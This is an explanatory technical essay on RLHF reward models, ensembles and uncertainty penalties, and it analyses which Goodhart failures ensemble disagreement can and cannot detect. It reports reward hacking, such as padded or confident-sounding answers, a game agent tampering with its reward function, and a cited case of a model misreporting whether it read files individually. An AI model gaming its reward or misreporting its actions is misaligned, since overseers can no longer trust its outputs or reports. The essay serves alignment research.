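# Which Goodhart Failures Uncertainty Penalties Can and Cannot Address

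## Reward models, ensembles and the uncertainty penalty

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a labeller (a person or another AI system) picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score is only a prediction of what a labeller would prefer, and some predictions are wrong, so training towards high scores also favours responses that the reward model overrates. One defence is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward of any response on which their scores differ.

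Suppose a user asks whether an astronaut on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, and a language model replies fluently and confidently, but falsely, that the astronaut could. Five reward models score the reply on a scale where 0 is an average response. If the scores are 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, some models have badly overrated the reply and others have not, and an uncertainty penalty can use that disagreement to lower its score. If the scores are 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, all five models have overrated the reply, and there is almost no disagreement to penalize. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) includes a real example of each case: an off-topic response that one ensemble member scored too high, and a long-winded reply that missed the question but still got a good score from every member.

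Under the claim examined here, an uncertainty penalty catches errors on which the reward models disagree, and these occur mainly on responses far from the training data. The penalty does not catch errors that all the models learned from the same labels, such as rewarding confident or flattering answers because labelers preferred them.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual training recipe rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

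$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, the labeler is equally likely to pick either. A gap of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeler picks the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 points to 88%.

To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$ over the dataset, where $y^+$ is the response the labeler chose and $y^-$ is the one they rejected. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. In the second case, the next update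 pushes the two scores towards the right order.

This procedure fits scores to labelers' choices without checking which answers are true. If labelers pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 73% of the time, the best-fitting scores put the wrong answer 1 point higher, and more labels of the same kind only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

### Optimizing a policy against the score

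The language model that produces the responses is called the policy. The simplest way to get higher scores out of it is best-of-n sampling: draw $n$ responses to a prompt, score them all, and keep the top one. The policy's weights stay as they were, but the distribution of the responses that users receive changes. Researchers measure the size of that change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n it is at most

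$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which comes to 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. Even a large $n$ therefore keeps the responses fairly close to what the policy would have produced anyway.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves, through many small updates that make high-scoring responses more likely, and it can move the policy much further. Developers usually restrain it with a KL penalty. Each response earns

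$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has an exact solution, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use as an idealized form of reinforcement learning. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The exponential makes scoring errors expensive. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the reward model overrates by half a point becomes about 150 times likelier, relative to the other responses, than its correct score would have made it.

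The KL penalty depends only on how far the policy moves from its starting point, so it penalises a move towards better answers as much as an equally large move towards overrated ones. Eisenstein and colleagues use this point to argue for better reward estimates, because a developer wants the policy to move wherever the improvement is real.

### Overoptimization

Pushing either method far enough typically leads to overoptimization, in which the true reward falls while the proxy reward, the score that training maximizes, continues to rise. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the reward in training climbing while separate evaluations of the model peak and then decline. It includes verbose, confident-sounding responses among those that score well without helping more.

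Measuring the fall precisely with human judges would take a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They called it the "gold" model and treated its score as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, tracking its gold score throughout.

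In both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning the gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, simple curves fitted the average gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked it at $n = 60{,}000$, so it passed a real prediction test. The coefficient $b$, which governs the decline, shrank smoothly as the proxies grew larger.

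Results for single prompts are much less regular than the averages. One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the proxy's top choice was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, the top choice was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

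Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The penalty stopped the policy earlier along the same curve, much as ending training sooner would have, and did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on training settings.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to see how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. In both their theory and their experiments, the best attainable gain grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested. If more labels help so little, it is appealing to get more out of the labels already collected, which is what an ensemble tries to do.

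The gold-model method leaves out a kind of error that matters a great deal for the claim about shared errors. The gold score is the truth by definition, so any lean in its labels towards confident or flattering answers cannot count as a mistake. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Real labelers may choose responses that only appear to match what they want, and the set-up leaves out the overoptimization that results.

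### Three ways to combine the members' scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, brought ensembles into the gold-model setting. Their standard ensemble has five members. All five train on the same comparisons with the same settings, and they differ only in the random seed, which fixes the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. For $k$ members with scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$, they compare three rules for turning the scores into one reward:

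$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

$$R_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i$$

$$R_{\text{penalty}} = \bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The mean reduces the effect of one member's error without removing it, so a single large overestimate can still make a bad response rank highest. The minimum guards against overestimates as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate, but the final score is always the lowest one any member gives. The last rule, the uncertainty penalty proper, subtracts the members' disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the developer chooses.

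Here are the two versions of the Great Wall reply again, next to a correct but plainly worded answer. The weight is $\lambda = 0.5$, which Coste and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling.

| Reply | Members' scores | Variance | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, scattered scores | 3, 2, 1, 0, −1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrong, uniformly high scores | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.99 |
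| Right, plainly worded | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

When the scores scatter, the mean ranks the wrong reply above the right one, 1.00 to 0.80. Both conservative rules reverse this order, and the penalty does so for any $\lambda$ above about 0.1. When the scores are uniformly high, all three rules rank the wrong reply first. Raising $\lambda$ does not help, because the two replies have the same variance and so receive the same penalty.

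The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores. If every score doubles, the means double but the variances quadruple, so a weight that suits one ensemble may be far too strong for another. Eisenstein and colleagues instead subtract the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the score. Either penalized score can replace $r(x,y)$ in best-of-n sampling or in reinforcement learning, where developers can also add the KL penalty.

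### A common zero

Bradley–Terry training does not guarantee that a score of 1 means the same thing for every member, although the table is based on that assumption. The formula contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant $C(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ does not change how well the model fits the comparisons. Each member can end up with its own constant for each prompt.

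The constants don't change how the mean ranks responses to a prompt, because they shift all the responses by the same amount, but they do distort the other two rules. For example, an ensemble might have two members, A and B, where B's scores for some prompt carry an extra 5 points. On a common scale, both members would give the first reply 1 point, while the second would get 2 points from A and 0 from B, so the true variances are 0 and 1. With B's extra points, the first reply scores 1 and 6, a variance of 6.25, and the second scores 2 and 5, a variance of 2.25. The penalty is now larger for the reply on which the members agree. The minimum is A's score for both replies, so B has no effect on it.

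Eisenstein and colleagues remove the free constant during training by adding a small term, proportional to $\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2$, that pulls the two scores of each pair towards a sum of zero. Among equally good fits, training then settles on one centred at zero. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, have no free constant and do not need this term. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, calls centring crucial and often overlooked, because without it the spread between ensemble members can be large for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

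Gao and colleagues recentred their models after training so that the starting policy's average score was 0. This single shift makes the models comparable overall, but it cannot remove an offset that varies from prompt to prompt. To remove that offset, one could subtract each ensemble member's average score over a sample of ordinary responses to the same prompt.

### Other sources of an uncertainty estimate

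Ensembles are the most common source of uncertainty estimates for reward models, but there are others. A Bayesian last layer keeps one network and treats the weights of its final layer as a probability distribution, so the uncertainty estimate grows for responses whose internal features the training comparisons rarely covered. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network several times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures the spread of the results. Quantile models predict several points of a distribution of scores, such as its 10th and 90th percentiles, and a cautious developer can optimize a low percentile. Some reward models output a mean and a variance directly, but *RewardUQ* classes that variance as noise in the judgements, not as epistemic uncertainty, which more evidence could reduce.

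## Four ways a proxy fails under optimization

A reward model can overrate the responses that training favours for several reasons, and you can't tell from a falling gold score which one applies. The model may have learned chance patterns in its training comparisons, scored responses unlike any in its data, or given credit for a feature that merely accompanies quality. The usual names for these causes come from a classification of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

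In December 2017, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a blog post that split Goodhart's law into at least four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. David Manheim then helped him turn the post into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), as MIRI's *New paper* (2018) explains. In the paper, a "regulator" wants to increase a goal $G$ but can act only on a metric $M$. In RLHF, the regulator is the developer, $G$ is the quality of a response and $M$ is its score. The regulator keeps the states in which $M$ reaches some threshold, much as best-of-n sampling keeps the response with the top score.

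### Regressional

If a metric differs from the goal at all, selecting for the metric also selects for the difference. The paper's model adds normally distributed noise to the goal:

$$M = G + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

A response with a very high score $M$ probably has both high quality $G$ and positive noise $\varepsilon$, so its quality is predictably lower than its score. If quality and noise are independent and both normal with mean zero and the same variance, responses that score 2 have an average quality of 1.

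In Garrabrant's example, height helps people play basketball, but the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well. A similar error can arise in a reward model when labelers misclick. If a few careless choices happen to favour answers that open with a rhetorical question, the reward model scores such answers slightly higher, and a search through thousands of responses for the highest score will tend to select them.

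Garrabrant considers this form the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid. He advises still choosing the highest-scoring option, which remains the best bet, and looking for a proxy that tracks the goal more closely. A second proxy with independent errors can give a fair estimate of how good the chosen option is. Manheim's follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, recommends limiting how hard the system optimizes or letting people keep correcting the metric.

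### Extremal

Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions.

In *model insufficiency*, one relationship holds everywhere, but the metric is too simple a version of it. The paper's formula abbreviates a straight-line approximation around an observed state $s_i$, which in full is

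$$M(s) = G(s_i) + G'(s_i)\,(s - s_i).$$

Suppose true quality is $G(s) = s - 0.1s^2$ and all the data lie between $s = 0$ and $s = 1$. The linear proxy $M = s$ is then off by at most 0.1 on the data. At $s = 5$, true quality peaks at 2.5 while the proxy gives 5, and at $s = 10$, true quality is back to 0 while the proxy gives 10. Similarly, a reward model trained on explanations with zero to three worked examples, where each example helped, might give the thirtieth example as much credit as the third.

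In a *change of regime*, the relationship itself is different beyond some point $a$:

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a. \end{cases}$$

With $a = 3$, $x = 0$ and $y = -5$, a response that scores 3 has quality 3, and one that scores 4 has quality −1. Even a perfect fit to the data below $a$ would not predict the drop. The paper's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. A reward model that processes only the first 2,000 words of a response would have a similar limit, because a policy could fill the rest with repetition without lowering its score.

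Krakovna and Kumar sort two well-known AI failures this way in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*. An agent in a boat-racing game circles endlessly to hit the same reward blocks instead of finishing the course, which they classify as a change of regime. Another agent breaks a vase because its reward function ignores vases, which they classify as model insufficiency.

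Garrabrant's remedy is to accept a high proxy value but not the most extreme one. One method is quantilization, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of ordinary options. Another is regularization, such as the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues expect extremal failure to account for most of the decline in their gold scores, and therefore for the coefficient $b$ in their curves. The gold score also climbs more slowly than the proxy score from the start, which they attribute to regressional failure.

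### Causal

Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal failures. Causal failure requires an intervention. The regulator changes part of the system, instead of choosing among the states it already produces, and this breaks the link that made the metric informative. The paper lists three places where the link can break.

- **A shared cause.** Some factor $X$ drives both metric and goal, and the regulator sets $X$ as high as it will go. Since $X$ no longer varies, only unrelated errors connect what remains of the metric to the goal. For example, a teacher who drills general test-taking skills may raise pupils' scores on two tests and weaken the correlation between them. The goal need not suffer, but further pressure on the metric achieves less.
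- **An intermediary.** The goal affects $X$, which affects the metric, and the regulator sets $X$ directly. The metric can rise while the goal stays where it was.
- **The metric itself.** A teacher changes the grades.

Tone can link knowledge to a reward model's score, because people who know an answer tend to write confidently and a confident tone raises the score. Training that makes every answer sound confident raises scores without adding knowledge, and tone no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Krakovna and Kumar illustrate tampering with the metric using a game called Rocks & Diamonds, where an agent that should deliver diamonds changes its reward function to reward rocks.

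Garrabrant suggests checking that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on it, or only sampling from what the system already produces. Manheim is pessimistic about the check, because even randomized trials can miss causal structure unless they test the factors in every combination.

Best-of-n sampling cannot cause a causal failure under these definitions, because it never changes the policy. If longer samples are usually more informative, the long answers it picks will usually be informative too, and any length unrelated to information acts as extra noise. Reinforcement learning, however, can make answers longer without making them more informative. Gao and colleagues use "causal failure" more loosely, applying it to selection as well, and expect it to look much like regressional failure in their data. The boundary between selection and intervention is also blurry for reinforcement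 learning, because the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective only reweights responses that the starting model could already produce, much as selection does.

### Adversarial

In adversarial failure, another agent with different goals causes the collapse. In one of the paper's models the agent knows which metric the regulator will use, and chooses its own metric accordingly:

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X.$$

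Here $R$ stands for the regulator, $A$ for the agent, $G_A$ for the agent's goal, and $X$ for the error in the regulator's metric, $M_R$. The agent first favours states where $G_A \cdot X$ is large, so the two are either both high or both very negative. The regulator then selects for a high $M_R$, which favours positive $X$, so the states that remain tend to have a high $G_A$.

The paper also covers cobra effects, in which the regulator offers an incentive. The name comes from a story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money. In reward modeling, a clear adversarial case would be a labeler bribed by a company to favour answers that mention its product. Garrabrant offers little remedy. Keeping the metric secret may work against people, but he doubts it would work against a superintelligent adversary.

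A policy in training is not obviously an agent of this sort. The updates make high-scoring responses more likely, whatever the source of the high scores, and this can go wrong even if the policy has no rival goal. In the paper's cobra model, the agent's goal after the incentive is its original goal plus the regulator's metric. If the policy has no original goal, only the metric is left, and the failure is ordinary optimization of a flawed proxy. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) likewise attributes the gap between score and quality to the proxy, not to the optimizer's intent. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) distinguishes between exploits that emerge from optimization and those that adversarial inputs elicit. Gao and colleagues set the adversarial form aside because they judged the models in their 2022 experiments too weak for such strategies,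 but they warned that later systems might be capable of them.

Some writers still call a policy's exploits adversarial, using the word to mean a search for weak points, whether or not there is a rival. Mind (2017), in *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, points out that changing a network's input to maximize its output is the standard problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs tuned until a network misjudges them. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) separates the mechanisms of failure from the question of whether anyone exploits them deliberately.

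### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critical blog post, argues that the regressional form is hardly Goodhart's law at all. Seven-footers are still better at basketball on average than shorter men, so height is as good a guide after people start selecting for it as it was before. It fails to find the very best player, but any imperfect measure would. The post would reserve the law for failures beyond this unavoidable error, though it grants that the size of the error may surprise people. Manheim and Garrabrant, by contrast, call the regressional form the most fundamental one because every inexact metric has it.

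For reward models, the answer depends on how the errors are distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the true reward always rises with the proxy if quality is normally distributed and the noise is independent of quality and either normal or confined to a narrow range. Noise of that kind cannot explain a falling gold score, which supports the critic. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the true reward can collapse when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Even under a KL penalty, some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true reward than the starting model. The reward models measured in the paper looked light-tailed, so the critic may be right about them, but the same is not guaranteed for other models.

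The same blog post argues that the adversarial class is too broad, because it could include a reward whose maximum is in the wrong place, a reward with the right maximum but misleading incentives along the way, and false reporting. It is also the only class defined by agents rather than statistics, which makes it hard to show that the four don't overlap. Manheim replied in the comments that his paper with Garrabrant had already presented this class as unfinished. He pointed to his later work, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which sorts failures among several agents into five kinds, including coordination failures and the spoofing of another agent's inputs. He added that all of them are single-agent failures triggered by misaligned goals or poor coordination. His reply concedes much of the point about overlap, since "adversarial"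 then describes what triggers an error rather than a fourth kind of error.

### Why answers grow longer

Suppose a policy's answers grow from 200 to 800 words during training, and users like the longer answers less. The reward model evidently scored longer answers higher, and it could have done so for several reasons.

Longer answers may have won more comparisons by luck. Even if labelers don't care about length, the longer answer wins at least 55 out of 100 comparisons about 18% of the time, and a reward model trained on such a sample may learn a small bonus for length, which would be a regressional failure. Alternatively, extra words may have improved answers in the training data, where answers stopped at 300 words, and the reward model may have extended that trend to longer answers. This would be an extremal failure, and Gao and colleagues use length as their example of it. They had also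 seen optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

If informative answers tended to be longer, the reward model could also have used length as a sign of information, and training then added words without adding information. Gao and colleagues also use length as their example of causal failure. Finally, labelers may like length for its own sake, perhaps because it looks like effort. This also fits the causal form, since adding words raises the score without improving quality, but here the reward model has predicted the labelers' preferences correctly.

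The long answers themselves may look the same in all four cases. Three questions help to tell the causes apart:

1. Would averaging over fresh draws of labels remove the error? Imagine many datasets of the same size, from the same labelers judging the same kinds of answers, with a reward model trained on each.
2. Would labels collected in the new region remove it? Here the same labelers compare 800-word answers with 200-word ones, and the developer retrains the reward model.
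3. Would the error survive unlimited labels from the same labelers, on every kind of answer?

| Why length earned credit | Form | Fresh draws remove it? | Labels in the new region remove it? | Survives unlimited labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers won by luck | Regressional | Yes | Partly | No |
| Longer answers were better up to 300 words | Extremal | No | Yes | No |
| Informative answers were longer | Causal | No | Yes, if labelers notice padding | No, if labelers notice padding |
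| Labelers like length itself | Causal | No | No | Yes |

Fresh draws of the data remove errors due to chance, because chance patterns favour length in some datasets and brevity in others. The other three errors remain, because every dataset of the same kind contains them. If an ensemble's members all train on one dataset rather than on fresh draws, they can share even the chance errors.

Gao and colleagues calculate what labels from the new region might be worth. If a developer trains a new reward model at $k$ evenly spaced stages of reinforcement learning, their curve for the gold score becomes

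$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k),$$

assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. The gain, $b\,d\log k$, offsets part of the decline. It does nothing about the regressional shortfall, which makes sense if each new reward model brings new accidents of its own. Adding the new labels to the old ones, instead of replacing them, would reduce the luck somewhat, hence the "partly" in the table.

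The two causal rows have opposite answers to the third question. More labels can correct a reward model that scores padding as information, provided the labelers recognize padding, but they cannot correct the labelers' own preference for padding. So we cannot tell whether better data from the same people would help just from knowing that a failure is causal.

The regressional form has a similar split. Krakovna and Kumar attribute it to the gap between what designers want and the best proxy that their chosen type of model can express. More labels would correct for chance errors in the labeling, but they cannot close that gap. Krakovna and Kumar are also unsure where to draw the line between regressional and extremal failure, because a poorly chosen type of model can be wrong in systematic ways.

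Manheim and Garrabrant note that the forms often occur together. Answers could easily grow longer for all four reasons at once, for example. A remedy for one form may do little for another. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski argues that calibration, or correcting estimates that are systematically too high or too low, helps with regressional failure but gives no assurance about extreme values that have rarely come up. He thinks adversarial failure calls for some randomness in the choice.

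Demski and Manheim also disagree about combining several imperfect metrics, which is close to what an ensemble does. Manheim argues in the comments that a mixture can protect against causal mistakes if a substantial part of its weight is on a metric that causes the goal. Demski worries that strong optimization may find an outcome that satisfies many of the wrong metrics and sacrifices the right one. Manheim's condition is hard to meet for reward models trained on the same labels, because a preference that the labelers share will influence every score in the mixture.

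*The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes a case in which a language model writes that it will read each file individually, then either does so or loads all the files in one batch. Nine human raters could not reliably tell the two apart from the text. Because the text is identical in both cases, no number of ratings of it would reveal what the model did, but a log of the model's actions would. The paper classes this failure as regressional, a label that might wrongly suggest averaging over more ratings as the remedy.

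## What disagreement between ensemble members measures

Disagreement between ensemble members reveals less of their error when they share more of it, and a short calculation gives the exact relationship.

### Shared and member-specific error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the errors of an ensemble with $J$ members. In the simplest version of their model, member $j$ gives a response the score

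$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ is the shared error, and $u_j$ is the member-specific error. The scores are on a common scale, with any constant offset for the prompt removed. Across the possible responses to a prompt, $c$ and the $u_j$ average zero and vary independently of one another, and every $u_j$ has the same variance, $\operatorname{Var}(u)$. If all the members like a confident tone, for example, $c$ is positive for confident answers and negative for hesitant ones.

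The average score has the error $c + \bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average of the $u_j$. Averaging $J$ independent errors divides their variance by $J$ but does nothing to $c$, so the error variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Disagreement depends on how far each score lies from the average. Since $q$ and $c$ are the same for every member, they cancel in the subtraction:

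$$r_j - \bar r = u_j - \bar u.$$

The average square of these differences is the average of $u_j^2$ minus $\bar u^2$. Its expected value is therefore $\operatorname{Var}(u) - \operatorname{Var}(u)/J$, or

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

The shared error does not appear in this formula. The two ensembles below have five members each, and each member has an error variance of 1.

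| Ensemble | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared error | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Mostly shared error | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The second ensemble has a tenth of the first's disagreement but 4.6 times its error variance, so a developer who took low disagreement as a sign of accuracy would choose the less accurate ensemble.

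Without shared error, disagreement divided by $J-1$ is a good estimate of the error variance of the average. In the first ensemble, this gives 0.80/4 = 0.20, which is exactly right. In the second, it gives 0.02, but the true value is 46 times as large.

With 100 members, the first ensemble's error variance falls to 0.01, while the second's falls only to 0.901. Afrin and Shihab express the effect of correlated errors as an effective number of members, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$, where $J$ is the actual number of members and $\rho$ is the correlation between two members' errors. In the second ensemble $\rho$ is 0.9, so five reward models are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

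Large shared errors occur in practice, at least in a neighbouring field. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied AI simulators of human users in different countries and found that 58% of their error variance was common to all the simulators. About 65% of this common part was also constant across countries, so it cancels when two countries are compared. Disagreement therefore predicted errors in these comparisons better than errors in single-country estimates. It was still a weak filter, since discarding the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement lowered the share of invalid ones only from 63.7% to 54.8%.

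### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

One might hope that some cleverer statistic than the variance would expose the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each response and averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Add $h$ to the true quality and subtract it from the shared error:

$$(q + h) + (c - h) + u_j = q + c + u_j.$$

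Every member's score for every response is the same as before, so anything calculated from the scores is also the same. But the true quality and the shared error are different. If $h = c$, the shared error is zero, and what was an error now counts as quality.

The Great Wall reply's scores of 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 could be fairly accurate for a reply whose quality is 2, or they could share an error of 2 on a reply whose quality is 0. We know which is true only because we know about the Great Wall.

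More comparisons from the same labelers do not help either. Suppose labelers choose between two responses according to $q + b$, where $b$ is their bias. Adding $h$ to $q$ and subtracting it from $b$ leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, so even unlimited comparisons would fit both versions equally well.

The proof does not rule out a link between disagreement and shared error. For example, both might be large on very strange responses, and a penalty on disagreement would then also reduce some shared error. But we cannot tell from the scores whether such a link exists.

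Additional assumptions can overcome the limit. For example, if a developer assumes that rewriting an answer in a more confident tone leaves its quality unchanged, then any resulting rise in its score must be error. But that assumption is knowledge about quality from outside the ensemble. An anchor, such as an exact check of the answer, also comes from outside the ensemble.

*Wrong Together* illustrates how much outside information can help. It used data from seven countries to estimate the simulators' bias on each question. Subtracting this estimate cut the average error in other countries from 0.194 to 0.129. As a control, the paper subtracted bias estimates taken from unrelated questions instead, which raised the error to 0.246.

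### More cautious ways to combine the scores

Perhaps the trouble lies in the penalty's formula, and a more pessimistic rule would do better. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a whole family of such rules from one principle. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the members with low scores but pays a cost for moving away from equal weights. The cost is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. The worst average that the adversary can achieve, including the cost, is what they call the effective reward:

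$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{-r_j/\beta}\right).$$

When $\beta$ is very large, almost no weight shifts and the effective reward is just the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the effective reward becomes the lowest member's score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the uncertainty penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. All three rules that Coste and colleagues tested are thus special cases or approximations of the same formula.

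Applied to the earlier replies about the Great Wall, the formula gives these values:

| Reply | Mean | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, scattered scores | 1.00 | 0.16 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, uniformly high scores | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.92 | 1.80 |
| Right, plainly worded | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The effective reward handles the scattered scores well, but however cautious the developer is, the wrong reply with uniformly high scores still ranks first, because the effective reward never falls below the lowest member's score at any $\beta$. No term $e^{-r_j/\beta}$ is larger than the term for the lowest score, so their average isn't either, and taking $-\beta\log$ of both sides gives $\tilde r \ge \min_j r_j$. The effective reward also never exceeds the mean score. The wrong reply therefore gets at least 1.80, its lowest score, and the right one gets at most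 0.80, its mean.

The variance penalty has no such floor. With $\lambda = 5$, which corresponds to $\beta = 0.1$, the scattered reply gets 1 − 5 × 2 = −9, far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues consider this overly pessimistic, because no weighting of the members' scores could justify it. The extra severity doesn't help against shared error either. As $\lambda$ grows, the ranking depends less on the scores and more on how well the members agree, so replies with a large shared error and little member-specific error rank high.

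The identification limit also applies to any other rule that uses only the ensemble members' scores, because such a rule must give a good reply and an overrated one the same reward if their scores are the same.

Hahami and colleagues point out two further weaknesses. With five members and normally distributed scores, the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%, so even the member-specific part is hard to measure for a single response. The second weakness is that the penalty comes from the decision to guard against the worst case, not from uncertainty alone. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper, with no adversary, adds $\sigma^2/2\beta$ to the mean instead of subtracting it.

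### Label noise and label bias

Labels can be wrong at random or wrong in a consistent direction, and the two have very different effects on a reward model. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the standard model of random mistakes, in which each recorded choice is the opposite of the true one with probability $\varepsilon$. (DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.) If $p$ is the probability that a labeler prefers the first response, the probability that the data show this preference is

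$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ this is $0.25 + 0.5p$. A preference of 90% becomes 70%, one of 60% becomes 55%, and an even split stays even. The better response still wins more than half of its comparisons, as it would at any flip rate below one half.

Random flips shrink the differences between scores. A response that is 1 point better wins 73% of comparisons without flips but only 62% with them, which corresponds to a lead of 0.47 points. Even a response that labelers always prefer wins only 75% of the recorded comparisons, so its apparent lead cannot exceed 1.10 points. Chowdhury and colleagues call this a bias, but it doesn't change which of the two responses scores higher. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly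 to choose among them, and shows that fitting noisy labels can recover the correct ranking under certain assumptions about the mistakes.

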